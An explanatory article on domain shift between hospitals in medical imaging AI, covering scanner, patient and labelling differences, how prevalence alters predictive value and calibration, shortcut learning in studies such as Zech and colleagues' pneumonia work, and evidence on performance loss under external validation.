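# Domain shift between hospitals in medical AI, and fine-tuning a diagnostic model on one hospital's data

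## What does it mean that two hospitals' data differ?

In medical AI, domain shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data the model receives in use, usually because the two come from different hospitals. A program that finds pneumonia on chest X-rays or cancer on mammograms can work well at the source hospital, which supplied its training data, and worse at a target hospital with different scanners, patients or labelling habits. *A Systematic Review of Cross-Population Shifts in Medical Imaging Analysis* (Musa, Prasad et al., 2026) calls this a key barrier to the clinical use of neural networks that otherwise reach expert-level accuracy.

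A common response to domain shift is fine-tuning, in which the target hospital trains the existing model further on a smaller set of its own cases. This can recover accuracy on local patients, but it can also make the model lose accuracy it had before. Whether fine-tuning is worthwhile depends partly on how the two hospitals' data differ, and they can differ in several distinct ways.

### The model and its training

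A diagnostic model takes an input x, such as an X-ray or a patient's record, and estimates the probability of a label y, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) writes this task as estimating P(y | x), the probability of the label given the input. The label is the answer the hospital has recorded as correct, which may be a biopsy result, a radiologist's reading, or sometimes only a phrase extracted from a report.

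Most such models are now neural networks, which are made of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable weights and passes the result on. The numbers that reach the last layer are called features, and they form a compressed description of the image, often a few thousand values long. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. The network learns to compute the features from raw pixels during training, without an engineer choosing them, so a change in the pixels that a radiologist would overlook can change the score.

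During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs labelled cases through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Developers hold back a validation set to monitor progress and a test set that they should use only at the end. But a test set from the source hospital comes from the same scanners and the same kind of patient as the training data, and Castro and colleagues warn that a good result on it often fails to carry over to new clinical data. External validation, which tests the model on data from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training, is the stricter check.

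Few hospitals have enough labelled cases of a disease to train a large network from scratch. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes RARE25, a contest to detect early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. The organisers released 3,095 training images, to their knowledge the largest public collection of its kind, but only 158 showed neoplasia, the abnormal growth that the teams had to find. All 11 teams in the final round started from a network already trained on other data. Several used one trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and others used one trained on GastroNet-5M, a collection of endoscopy images.

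This earlier round is pretraining. It can use human labels or be self-supervised, with targets that a computer derives from the images. In one common self-supervised method, the network is trained to recognise that two distorted copies come from the same picture. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) gives the usual reason pretrained features remain useful at another site: the images share low-level structure even where scanners and protocols differ.

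Fine-tuning then adapts the pretrained network to the task or the hospital. Training only the last layer is called linear probing, and training every layer is called full fine-tuning. The RARE25 team iRARE trained only the last layer for several passes through the data, then trained the whole network. Models that use hospital records can also be fine-tuned either way. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts death in hospital from the records of seven Toronto hospitals, and trained only its final layer when fine-tuning it for a target hospital.

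### Acquisition, population and annotation shift

Imagine a list of every case that passes through a hospital, each with its input and its label. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the frequency of each combination. Two hospitals' data differ when their joint distributions differ, and there are two ways to factor the distribution to see where:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

Here P(x) is the distribution of images that the hospital produces, and P(y | x) is how likely each label is for a given image. P(y) is how common the disease is, and P(x | y) is how images of ill and healthy patients look at that hospital. Castro and colleagues add a variable, z, for the patient's actual anatomy, which the image measures imperfectly. Including z can separate differences between scanners, which affect P(x | z), from differences between patients, which affect P(z).

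Acquisition shift is a change in P(x | z), where the same body produces a different image because the scanner, protocol, stain or image processing differs. In terms of P(x, y), it changes P(x | y) but not how common the disease is. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran a Google mammography model on screening images from five services of Britain's National Health Service. The model recalled 6.3% of women for further tests on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% on a newer Hologic machine. The two machines screened different women, so some of the gap may come from the patients, but Kelly and colleagues found performance essentially consistent across manufacturers and singled out the difference between these two machines as a shift.

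Population shift, in the broad sense, is a change in who the patients are. It covers changes in the make-up of the population, P(z), the prevalence of the disease, P(y), and how the disease appears in the body, P(z | y), which Castro and colleagues treat separately. In Subasri and colleagues' counts from the Toronto hospitals, patients at community hospitals were about 1.8 times as likely to have come from a nursing home as patients at academic ones. Severity can also differ. Musa and colleagues note that diagnosis comes late in poorly resourced settings, so patients often arrive with advanced disease. A network trained on their images gets few examples of early lesions.

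Annotation shift is a change in P(y | x), meaning that the same image would get a different label at another hospital. Castro and colleagues give the example of an international project in which some centres follow slightly different grading scales, or in which senior radiologists label the images at one hospital and trainees at another. No model can agree with both hospitals on an image they label differently. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy other than reconciling the labels or redoing some of the labelling.

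Much of the machine-learning literature uses other names. In *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) call it covariate shift when P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not, label shift when P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not, and concept shift when P(y | x) changes. Papers usually class acquisition shift as covariate shift, as Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) do in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. This is an idealisation, because if a new machine renders all tissue brighter, a bright patch is weaker evidence of cancer than it was on the old machine, so P(y | x) changes too.

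Real pairs of hospitals tend to differ in several of these ways at once. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) compares skin photographs from several clinics in the United States with photographs from Australia and New Zealand. The two sets differed in equipment, demographics, disease prevalence and season. Hospitals also leave their own marks on images, and a network can use these as shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but are unrelated to the disease. Identifying which difference is present is useful because, as Roschewitz and colleagues point out, a correction designed for a change in prevalence can badly degrade calibration if the real cause is a new scanner.

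### The same differences over time

One hospital's data can also change over time in all of these ways. The hospital may replace a scanner or update its image-processing software, the population it serves may age, or a new guideline may change the boundary between mild and moderate disease. Guan and colleagues treat changes over time and differences between hospitals as mathematically equivalent, because both involve comparing two samples.

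Not every such event causes a detectable shift in the data. In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues detected shifts at one hospital when doctors there changed how often they ordered two blood tests, one for heart failure and one for clotting. They also detected shifts in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19. They detected no shift when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects damage to the heart muscle.

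### Measuring a model

A diagnostic model flags a patient when its score is above a chosen value, called the operating threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the standard performance measures with ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. When tested on 894 women with a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 578, including 414 of the 434 who had a malignant tumour.

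Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients (here, those with a benign tumour) whom it does not flag, which was 296 of 460, or 64%. Both are calculated from the true diagnosis, which nobody knows when the model flags a patient. The doctor therefore wants to know the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, which was 414 of 578, or 72%. Setting the threshold low is a medical decision to accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each extensive operation on a woman who has cancer.

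Two further measures need no threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that the model scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1; ADNEX reached 0.91. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of patients with a prediction of 0.8 are ill. ADNEX ranked the women well but underestimated their risk on average, with 23% more cancers than its predicted probabilities added up to.

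### What prevalence does to a flag

Suppose two hospitals each use the same model, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, on 1,000 patients. The disease affects 10% of patients at hospital A and 1% at hospital B.

| | Hospital A (10% ill) | Hospital B (1% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 10 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 9 |
| Healthy patients | 900 | 990 |
| False flags | 90 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 50% | 8.3% |

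The model is the same in both columns, down to the last weight. Writing π for the prevalence, the general formula is

positive predictive value = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

and π is the only term that has moved. Doctors at hospital A find disease behind every second flag; at hospital B they work through eleven false alarms for each patient they find, and may well stop looking. The example is a kind one to the model, since it holds P(x | y) fixed. If the patients at hospital B also have earlier and fainter disease, sensitivity drops too.

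The same difference in prevalence also makes the model's scores miscalibrated. If a score of 0.5 is correct at hospital A, half of the patients there with that score are ill. The odds of disease given an image are the prior odds multiplied by a factor that depends only on P(x | y). The prior odds are 1:9 at hospital A and 1:99 at hospital B, so the correct score for an identical image falls from 0.5 to about 0.08.

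RARE25 shows the effect on real images. The winning team's model had an AUROC of 0.920 on the full test set, in which about 12% of the images showed neoplasia. At the threshold that caught 90% of the neoplasia, 32% of its flags were correct. Jaspers and colleagues then resampled the neoplasia images so that there was one for every hundred images without it, which is closer to the ratio in routine surveillance. The share of correct flags fell to 3.5%. These figures imply that the model flagged roughly a quarter of the images without neoplasia. That may be tolerable when one image in eight shows neoplasia, but when only about one in a hundred does, nearly all flags are false alarms.

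### Level AUROC, useless threshold

The AUROC does not reflect any of this, because it compares one ill patient with one healthy patient at a time, regardless of how many of each there are. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested the consequences on 30 medical image tasks in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. They tuned their models on one mix of classes and tested them on mixes up to ten times more imbalanced. Calibration error generally grew with the difference between the mixes, and thresholds tuned on the development data were no longer the best ones. The AUROC did not reveal either problem.

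The AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so changing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect it. Van Calster and colleagues give the extreme example of dividing every ADNEX probability by 100. The AUROC remains 0.91, but no woman can reach the 10% threshold because the highest possible probability is now 1%.

A new scanner can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) set a mammography model's threshold on Hologic images, then applied the model to images from another manufacturer, IMS Giotto. The AUROC stayed about the same, so the scores still separated positive from negative cases, but many cases now fell on the wrong side of the threshold. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for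 a perfect one, was only 0.295. It rose to 0.651 when they mapped the new scores back onto the old distribution, without retraining the model.

Kelly and colleagues encountered this problem when they ran the Google model at 12 London screening sites in 2023, without letting it affect care. They had set its threshold on mammograms from 2016. Its AUROC for individual breasts was 0.98 in both the old and new data. But in about the first two weeks, it recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the team adjusted the threshold, the model's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

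Moving a threshold is easy, and so is recalibration, which adjusts the probabilities to local frequencies without changing the network. Van Calster and colleagues note that the usual recalibration method keeps patients in the same order, so it cannot raise the AUROC. If a new hospital's images have made the model's ranking of patients worse, the problem is in the features or in how the last layer weights them.

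## Why does a model trained at one hospital do worse at another?

A diagnostic model's weights stay the same when it moves to a new hospital, so any loss of accuracy must come from differences in how the data are acquired, which patients are seen or how cases are labeled, or from the model's reliance on a shortcut that worked only at the hospital where it was trained.

### Scanners and protocols

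The scanner's settings and the manufacturer's image-processing software affect the pixel values, which affect the features. If f is the features of a patient's image on the old scanner, d is the change a new scanner makes to them, and w is the weights of the last layer, then the weighted sum changes from w·f to w·(f + d), a difference of w·d. If w·d is the same for every patient, the patients' ranking stays the same and only the threshold is wrong, which is roughly what happened to the mammography model on Giotto images. If w·d varies between patients, some healthy patients score above ill patients they used to score below, and the AUROC falls.

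Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) measured the fall in AUROC for different imaging types in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*. They split each of seven public datasets into two groups by scanner manufacturer, trained a separate network on each group, and tested each network on held-out images from both groups. They repeated this ten times. The table gives the change in AUROC when the test images came from the other group.

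| Imaging type | Task | Change in AUROC for each network |
|---|---|---|
| MRI | Prostate tumour | −0.286, −0.035 |
| MRI | Breast cancer stage | −0.072, +0.005 |
| X-ray | Enlarged heart | −0.018, −0.116 |
| CT | Kidney tumour | −0.056 (one network reported) |
| CT | Malignant lung nodule | −0.032, −0.048 |
| CT | Head and neck tumour | −0.018, −0.015 |
| CT | Papillomavirus in throat cancer | +0.002, +0.013 |

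The average loss was 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT. Guo and colleagues suggest that this order reflects how much the imaging settings can vary. In MRI, the timing and strength of the radio pulses change which tissues look bright. X-ray images depend on the energy, dose and angle of the beam. CT scanners also differ, for example in slice thickness, but CT is much more standardised because its pixel values are densities on a fixed scale, with water at 0 and air at −1,000. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

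The order is also less certain than it looks from the averages. Most of the MRI loss comes from one network, which was trained on Siemens prostate images and scored 0.791 on Siemens images but 0.505, about the level of chance, on the rest. Without it, the average MRI loss is 0.034. (The paper's appendix contradicts this result, describing the Siemens network as the one that transferred well.) The X-ray average comes from a single Brazilian hospital. The manufacturer groups also contained different patients, so part of any loss could be population shift. Still, AUROC fell in 11 of the 14 comparisons that Guo and colleagues ran. They also added random noise to the training images, in case the scanners differed mainly in graininess, but this lowered accuracy on both scanners.

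A model that reads digitised tissue slides can do worse when the slides come from a different scanner. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) tested a standard detector of dividing cells on 200 breast cancer cases from four scanners. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, averaged 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner, and 0.325 when the training images came from a single other scanner.

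Newer pathology networks can handle differences in staining and scanning better. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* describes controlled experiments on these differences with seven models and soft-tissue tumours. Several foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data for reuse in many tasks, had encouraging results. They were most robust when the training set included a few slides with varied stains.

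### Patients

A model's sensitivity is an average over the ill patients at a hospital, so it depends on how ill they are. Suppose a model flags 95% of advanced cases and 60% of early ones at every hospital. Its sensitivity is 88% at a referral centre where four in five cases are advanced, but 67% at a clinic where only one in five is. Specificity similarly depends on the mix of patients without the disease, because pneumonia is easier to rule out in a clear lung than in one with fluid or a tumour. *From Adults to Children* (2026) notes that patients' age can also change how images look and which findings they contain.

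Differences of this kind were large in the best-known study of the problem, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: Mount Sinai in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and a network in Indiana. Patients were 63 years old on average at Mount Sinai and 47 at the NIH. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images were of outpatients. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of images at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana, and fluid around the lungs in 46.1%, 11.9% and 3.7%, respectively.

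Zech and colleagues trained one network on Mount Sinai's images and another on the NIH's, then tested both at all three sites. The AUROCs for pneumonia were:

| Training data | Mount Sinai | NIH | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |

Each network did significantly worse at the other network's hospital than at the one where it was trained. In Indiana the differences were not significant, but there were only 39 pneumonia cases there, so the test could have missed a real drop in performance.

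The table's columns compare the two networks on the same hospital's images. The Mount Sinai network's score fell by 0.085 when it was tested at the NIH, but the NIH's own network reached only 0.750 there, 0.033 higher than the imported one. The NIH images were apparently harder for any network to classify, or their labels were noisier, so part of the 0.085 drop came from the test set, which a simple before-and-after comparison would not show. At Mount Sinai, the local network scored 0.107 higher than the imported one. These gaps are only rough estimates of how much performance is lost by training elsewhere, because Mount Sinai had about ten times as many pneumonia cases to learn from.

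### Labels

A model learns where to draw the line between ill and healthy from the source hospital's labels, but at the target hospital it is judged against that hospital's own labels. If the source hospital labels a faint shadow as pneumonia and the target hospital requires firmer evidence, the model will flag cases that the target hospital counts as false alarms.

Zech and colleagues used three datasets, each labelled in a different way. Curators in Indiana read the radiologists' reports and labelled the images by hand. A program with handwritten rules extracted the NIH labels from reports. For Mount Sinai, the team trained its own program on 405 hand-labelled reports and counted pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist raised it as a possibility. Radiologists also differ in how readily they mention a possible diagnosis. Some of the gap between pneumonia rates of 34% and 1% therefore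 comes from labelling, although the inpatients at Mount Sinai were surely sicker too.

Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues (2025) measured how much the labelling program alone can change a model's test results in *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification*. They took a network trained on inpatient X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested it on 259,361 X-rays of outpatients at the city's Veterans Affairs (VA) medical centre. They extracted the VA labels from the radiology reports twice, once with CheXpert, which applies rules to the text, and once with CheXbert, a language model built for the same job. The images and the network's outputs were the same in both cases, but the AUROC for an enlarged heart was 0.753 with CheXpert's labels and 0.862 with CheXbert's. For pneumonia, it was 0.683 with CheXpert's labels and 0.755 with CheXbert's.

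CheXpert and CheXbert are programs that extract labels from radiology reports. CheXpert found an enlarged heart in 31,461 studies and CheXbert in 21,151. CheXbert is probably more accurate, since its findings matched the diagnoses in patients' records more often. The choice of program changed the network's AUROC for an enlarged heart by 0.109. By comparison, with CheXpert's labels, the network scored only 0.040 lower at the VA than on held-out images from the source hospital. When a study compares hospitals using labels extracted from reports, a difference in labelling can easily be mistaken for a failure of the network.

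### The year of the examination

The network in the VA study transferred well overall. Its AUROC at the VA differed significantly from its AUROC on held-out source images for only two of the 14 labels, falling from 0.727 to 0.519 for a widened central chest and from 0.876 to 0.793 for medical devices. For four labels it was slightly higher at the VA, even though 93% of the VA's patients were men and the source hospital's patients were about evenly split between men and women.

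The year of the exam affected performance more than the patient's age or sex. The training images dated from 2011 to 2016 and the VA images from 2010 to 2022. For exams from 2020 to 2022, the AUROC dropped on every label except consolidation and a category of less common abnormalities of the lung's lining.

The drop must come from some change in scanners, patients or labels, because a later date cannot change a score by itself. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that the increasing time since the training years and the pandemic may explain the drop. But they had no label for COVID-19, and several findings also became more common over the period, so the data do not separate these explanations.

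### A model that recognises only the hospital

A model can also do worse at another hospital because it learned shortcuts, which are features that predict the label without being signs of the disease. Any feature that predicts the label reduces the training error, whether it comes from the lung or from a marker in the corner of the image. When disease is much more common at one hospital than at another, which hospital an image came from also predicts the label.

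Suppose developers pool 10,000 X-rays from hospital A, where 34% of patients have pneumonia, with 10,000 from hospital B, where 1% do.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 3,400 | 100 |
| Healthy patients | 6,600 | 9,900 |

A model ignores the lungs entirely and gives every image from A a score of 0.34 and every image from B a score of 0.01. To find its AUROC, draw one ill and one healthy patient at random from the pool:

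- In 58.3% of such pairs the ill patient is from A and the healthy one from B, so the model ranks them correctly.
- In 40.6% both are from the same hospital and have identical scores, which counts as half correct.
- In the remaining 1.1% the ill patient is from B and the healthy one from A, so the ranking is wrong.

The pooled AUROC is 0.583 + 0.406/2, or about 0.79. Within either hospital, every patient has the same score, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The model is also perfectly calibrated, since 34% of the patients with a score of 0.34 are ill.

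The usual test, on a random sample held back from the 20,000 images, cannot reveal the problem because the sample comes from the same two hospitals in the same proportions. Knowing the hospital helps predict disease as much in the test set as it did in training. The model hasn't overfitted in the ordinary sense, so its training and test results agree. Keeping all of one patient's images on the same side of the split doesn't reveal the problem either, and a larger test set only makes the estimate of 0.79 more precise. To detect the problem, developers have to calculate the AUROC separately within each hospital or test the model at a third one.

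### The pneumonia study of 2018

Zech and colleagues trained a network on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH. It reached an AUROC of 0.931 on a pooled test set from the two hospitals, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Those two scores were about the same as those of networks trained on one hospital's images. On images from Indiana, it scored 0.815.

After outside review, the team also tested a model that ranked patients only by their hospital's average pneumonia rate. It scored 0.861 on the pooled test set, which is higher than 0.79 because the two hospitals contributed unequal numbers of images. The published figures imply that about three-quarters of the ill–healthy pairs in that test set consisted of an ill patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH. To reach 0.931 overall, the pooled network must have ranked nearly all of those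 pairs correctly.

The pooled network's AUROC of 0.931 was misleading, so the fall to 0.815 in Indiana is not evidence that the move harmed its performance. The pooled network had the highest AUROC of the three networks there, though with so few cases the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.745 to 0.885.

A network can use the hospital as a clue only if it can identify the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained another network to name the hospital system, and it correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and the tokens differed between sites. Cropping out the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, because when the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty. Subtle differences in how images are acquired,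 processed or compressed could leave such traces.

The team built five artificial training cohorts to test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible. Every cohort had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, pooled test | AUROC, Indiana |
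|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the pooled test accurately predicted performance in Indiana. Every imbalance raised the pooled AUROC, and each network trained on an imbalanced cohort did significantly worse in Indiana than on its own pooled test. This is strong evidence that the networks' reliance on the hospital inflated the internal results. The evidence that this reliance also made them worse in Indiana is weaker, because although the AUROCs there fell, the confidence intervals for the balanced and most imbalanced cohorts overlap.

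Training and testing at a single hospital does not remove the risk. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The pneumonia rate was also higher on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The team noticed the difference in equipment only later, when they looked through the images by hand.

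### COVID-19 and complete confounding

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published models that appeared to detect the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Few images of COVID-19 patients were available, so developers often took the positive cases from one collection and the negative cases from another. When they did, an image's source predicted its label perfectly. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington called this worst-case confounding, and suspected that the models had learned to recognise which collection an image came from.

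In a study described by the university's Allen School (2021), a team trained several networks on a dataset assembled in the same way as in the published work. The networks did well on held-out images from that dataset, but their accuracy halved on images from outside hospitals. To find out which features mattered, the team used generative networks and saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score. The networks had relied on left–right markers, the corners of the image and the position of the patient, in addition to the lungs or instead of them.

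The researchers also trained networks on a second dataset, which they expected to be less confounded because all its images came from one region. Accuracy dropped by a similar amount on outside data, so using a single region was evidently not enough to remove the shortcuts. Janizek noted that the available corrections for confounding work when source and disease are partially associated, but fail when the association is perfect, because the data then contain no ill patients from the source of the negative images. DeGrave thought hospitals had probably not used these models much in care, since they mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests.

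### Shortcuts in current models

The networks in both studies were small by today's standards. Current foundation models learn from far more images, usually without labels, which might make their performance depend less on the hospital.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined ten pathology models and found that their features predicted the hospital an image came from more accurately than the type of tissue or cancer. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the hospital could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy for nine of the ten. It also summarises a later comparison of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, which found that none was fully robust to differences between hospitals, though models with more training data tended to do better.

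*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a network's diagnoses do not necessarily depend on the hospital just because its features reveal which hospital an image came from. The review cites an experiment that removed most of the hospital information from one pathology model's features. The AUROC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUROC for identifying the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. However, De Jong and colleagues offer evidence that diagnoses do depend on the hospital. When classifiers built on the features named the wrong cancer type, the errors traced back to images of other cancers from the same hospital.

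A more direct test is to vary the association between hospital and diagnosis, as Zech and colleagues did. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (*Do Center Biases Propagate?*, 2026) did this with six pathology foundation models and slides of skin, breast and lung cancer. For each of four datasets, they used two hospitals and kept the number of training slides fixed. They measured the association with Cramér's V, which is 0 when hospital and diagnosis are unrelated and 1 when each hospital supplies only one of the two diagnoses, as in the COVID-19 datasets. The test slides always had a V of 0, so a classifier that relied on the hospital would lose accuracy.

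Accuracy fell as V rose for all the models and datasets, in most cases substantially when the association was strong. But the models differed a great deal. Averaged over the range of V and the four datasets, with the same method for combining parts of a slide, CONCH had a balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 85% and KAIKO 67%. These averages reflect both general skill and resistance to the shortcut. CONCH and KEEP, another model pretrained on both images and text, stayed notably accurate on one of the breast cancer datasets even at high V. Their features also carried the least information about the hospital. Applying ComBat, a standard statistical correction for differences between sites, lowered the average accuracy in 34 of 48 configurations.

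In chest X-rays, a well-known shortcut is the drain that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network can learn to detect the drain, which is easier to find than the collapse. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) tested MedCLIP, a model pretrained on chest X-rays and medical text, by freezing the network and training linear classifiers on its features. The AUROC for a collapsed lung was 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. Another group had tested an older network on the same NIH collection and found AUROCs of 0.940 with drains and 0.770 without.

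The smaller gap may be progress, but the drain labels are too unreliable to be sure. A program generated the labels for patients without a collapsed lung, and when Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images, they found drains in three that the program had labelled drain-free. They also found signs of a scanner shortcut in a Spanish collection, where nearly all the images of collapsed lungs came from one manufacturer's machines. That evidence is also uncertain, because the other manufacturer's test images included only four cases.

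General-purpose models use similar cues. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), researchers prompted such a model to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the concepts that most influenced its answers corresponded to pacemaker wires and electrocardiogram leads, which indicate that a doctor already suspected illness. According to *RoentMod* (2025), a model trained to report many findings at once can also use one finding as a proxy for another that often accompanies it.

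Some of these shortcuts are hard to catch even with external validation. Hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a model that detects drains may do well on another hospital's archive. Zech and colleagues warned that such a model could fail in an emergency department, where patients with a collapsed lung arrive before anyone has inserted a drain.

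## How much accuracy is lost, and how often?

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covers 83 studies published between January 2015 and April 2021. Of the 86 algorithms in those studies, 70 (81%) scored lower on outside data than on their developers' own data. On a scale from 0 to 1, 42 (49%) lost at least 0.05, and 21 (24%) scored much lower, losing at least 0.10.

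If moving to another hospital made no difference, about half of the scores would fall by chance and the rest would rise, so a fall in 70 of 86 is strong evidence of a general loss. The typical size of the loss is harder to estimate because the studies used different measures, their outside datasets were usually small, and some of the worst results may never have been published. Yu and colleagues found no characteristic of a study that predicted the loss. Radiology Business reports in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* that even the size of the training set and the number of institutions that supplied it had no significant effect. But the studies varied so much that a real benefit from more data or more institutions could easily have been missed.

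Later reviews are narrower and mostly find the same pattern. All six models in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) did somewhat worse on outside data, often with the largest drop in specificity. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (2026) lists a model with an AUROC of 0.911 at its original site and between 0.760 and 0.865 at four others. Another model in the same review scored 0.720 at its original site, 0.577 at one outside hospital and 0.798 at another, so a single external test could have made it look either useless or improved.

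Some meta-analyses that seem to find no loss compare different models in different studies, so they provide little evidence about what happens to one model when it moves to another hospital. In *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning for Detecting Referable Age-Related Macular Degeneration* (2026), for example, average sensitivity was 0.91 in studies with external validation and 0.90 in studies without it. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) also raises the possibility that teams with strong models are more willing to test them elsewhere. Only 18.8% of the studies in that review had done any external validation.

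Accuracy can also vary widely from study to study, even when the average is high. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (2026) gives a pooled sensitivity of 0.92 for studies with internal validation only and 0.90 for those with independent external validation. The 95% prediction interval for the external studies, the range where the sensitivity in another such study would probably fall, runs from 0.32 to 0.99.

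### Four collections of chest X-rays

Reviews combine results for different diseases, imaging methods and measures. Rafferty and Rajan (2025) kept these the same in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*. They trained seven network designs on each of four public collections of chest X-rays: CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from Boston, ChestX-ray14 from the NIH and PadChest from a hospital in Spain. They then tested every network on all four. The networks were trained to recognise five diseases and the label "no finding" on X-rays taken from the same direction. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the seven designs.

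| Training data | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| PadChest | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

Networks averaged 0.88 on the collection they were trained on and 0.63 on other collections. Scores on other collections depended more on the pair of training and test collections than on the network's design, ranging from 0.51 to 0.82 across pairs but only from 0.57 to 0.66 across designs. Networks trained on ChestX-ray14 did fairly well on PadChest, and vice versa, but no network trained on another collection did well on CheXpert.

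Rafferty and Rajan also calculated the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity at every threshold. It fell further than the AUROC, from an average of 0.65 to 0.28, and they conclude that domain shift harms the ranking of patients less than it harms calibration and the detection of positive cases. But random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 and an AUPRC of only about 0.17 here, the average frequency of a label. The networks lost about two-thirds of their advantage over random scoring in AUROC and three-quarters in AUPRC, which is not a large difference. In 31 of the 84 outside tests the AUROC was below 0.55, so the ranking was little or no better than random.

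The F1 score, which depends on a threshold, fell from an average of 0.74 to between 0.23 and 0.40 in nearly every outside test. Rafferty and Rajan had set the thresholds on the source collection and left them unchanged. At those thresholds, most networks flagged almost everything in other collections, so sensitivity stayed high but specificity fell sharply.

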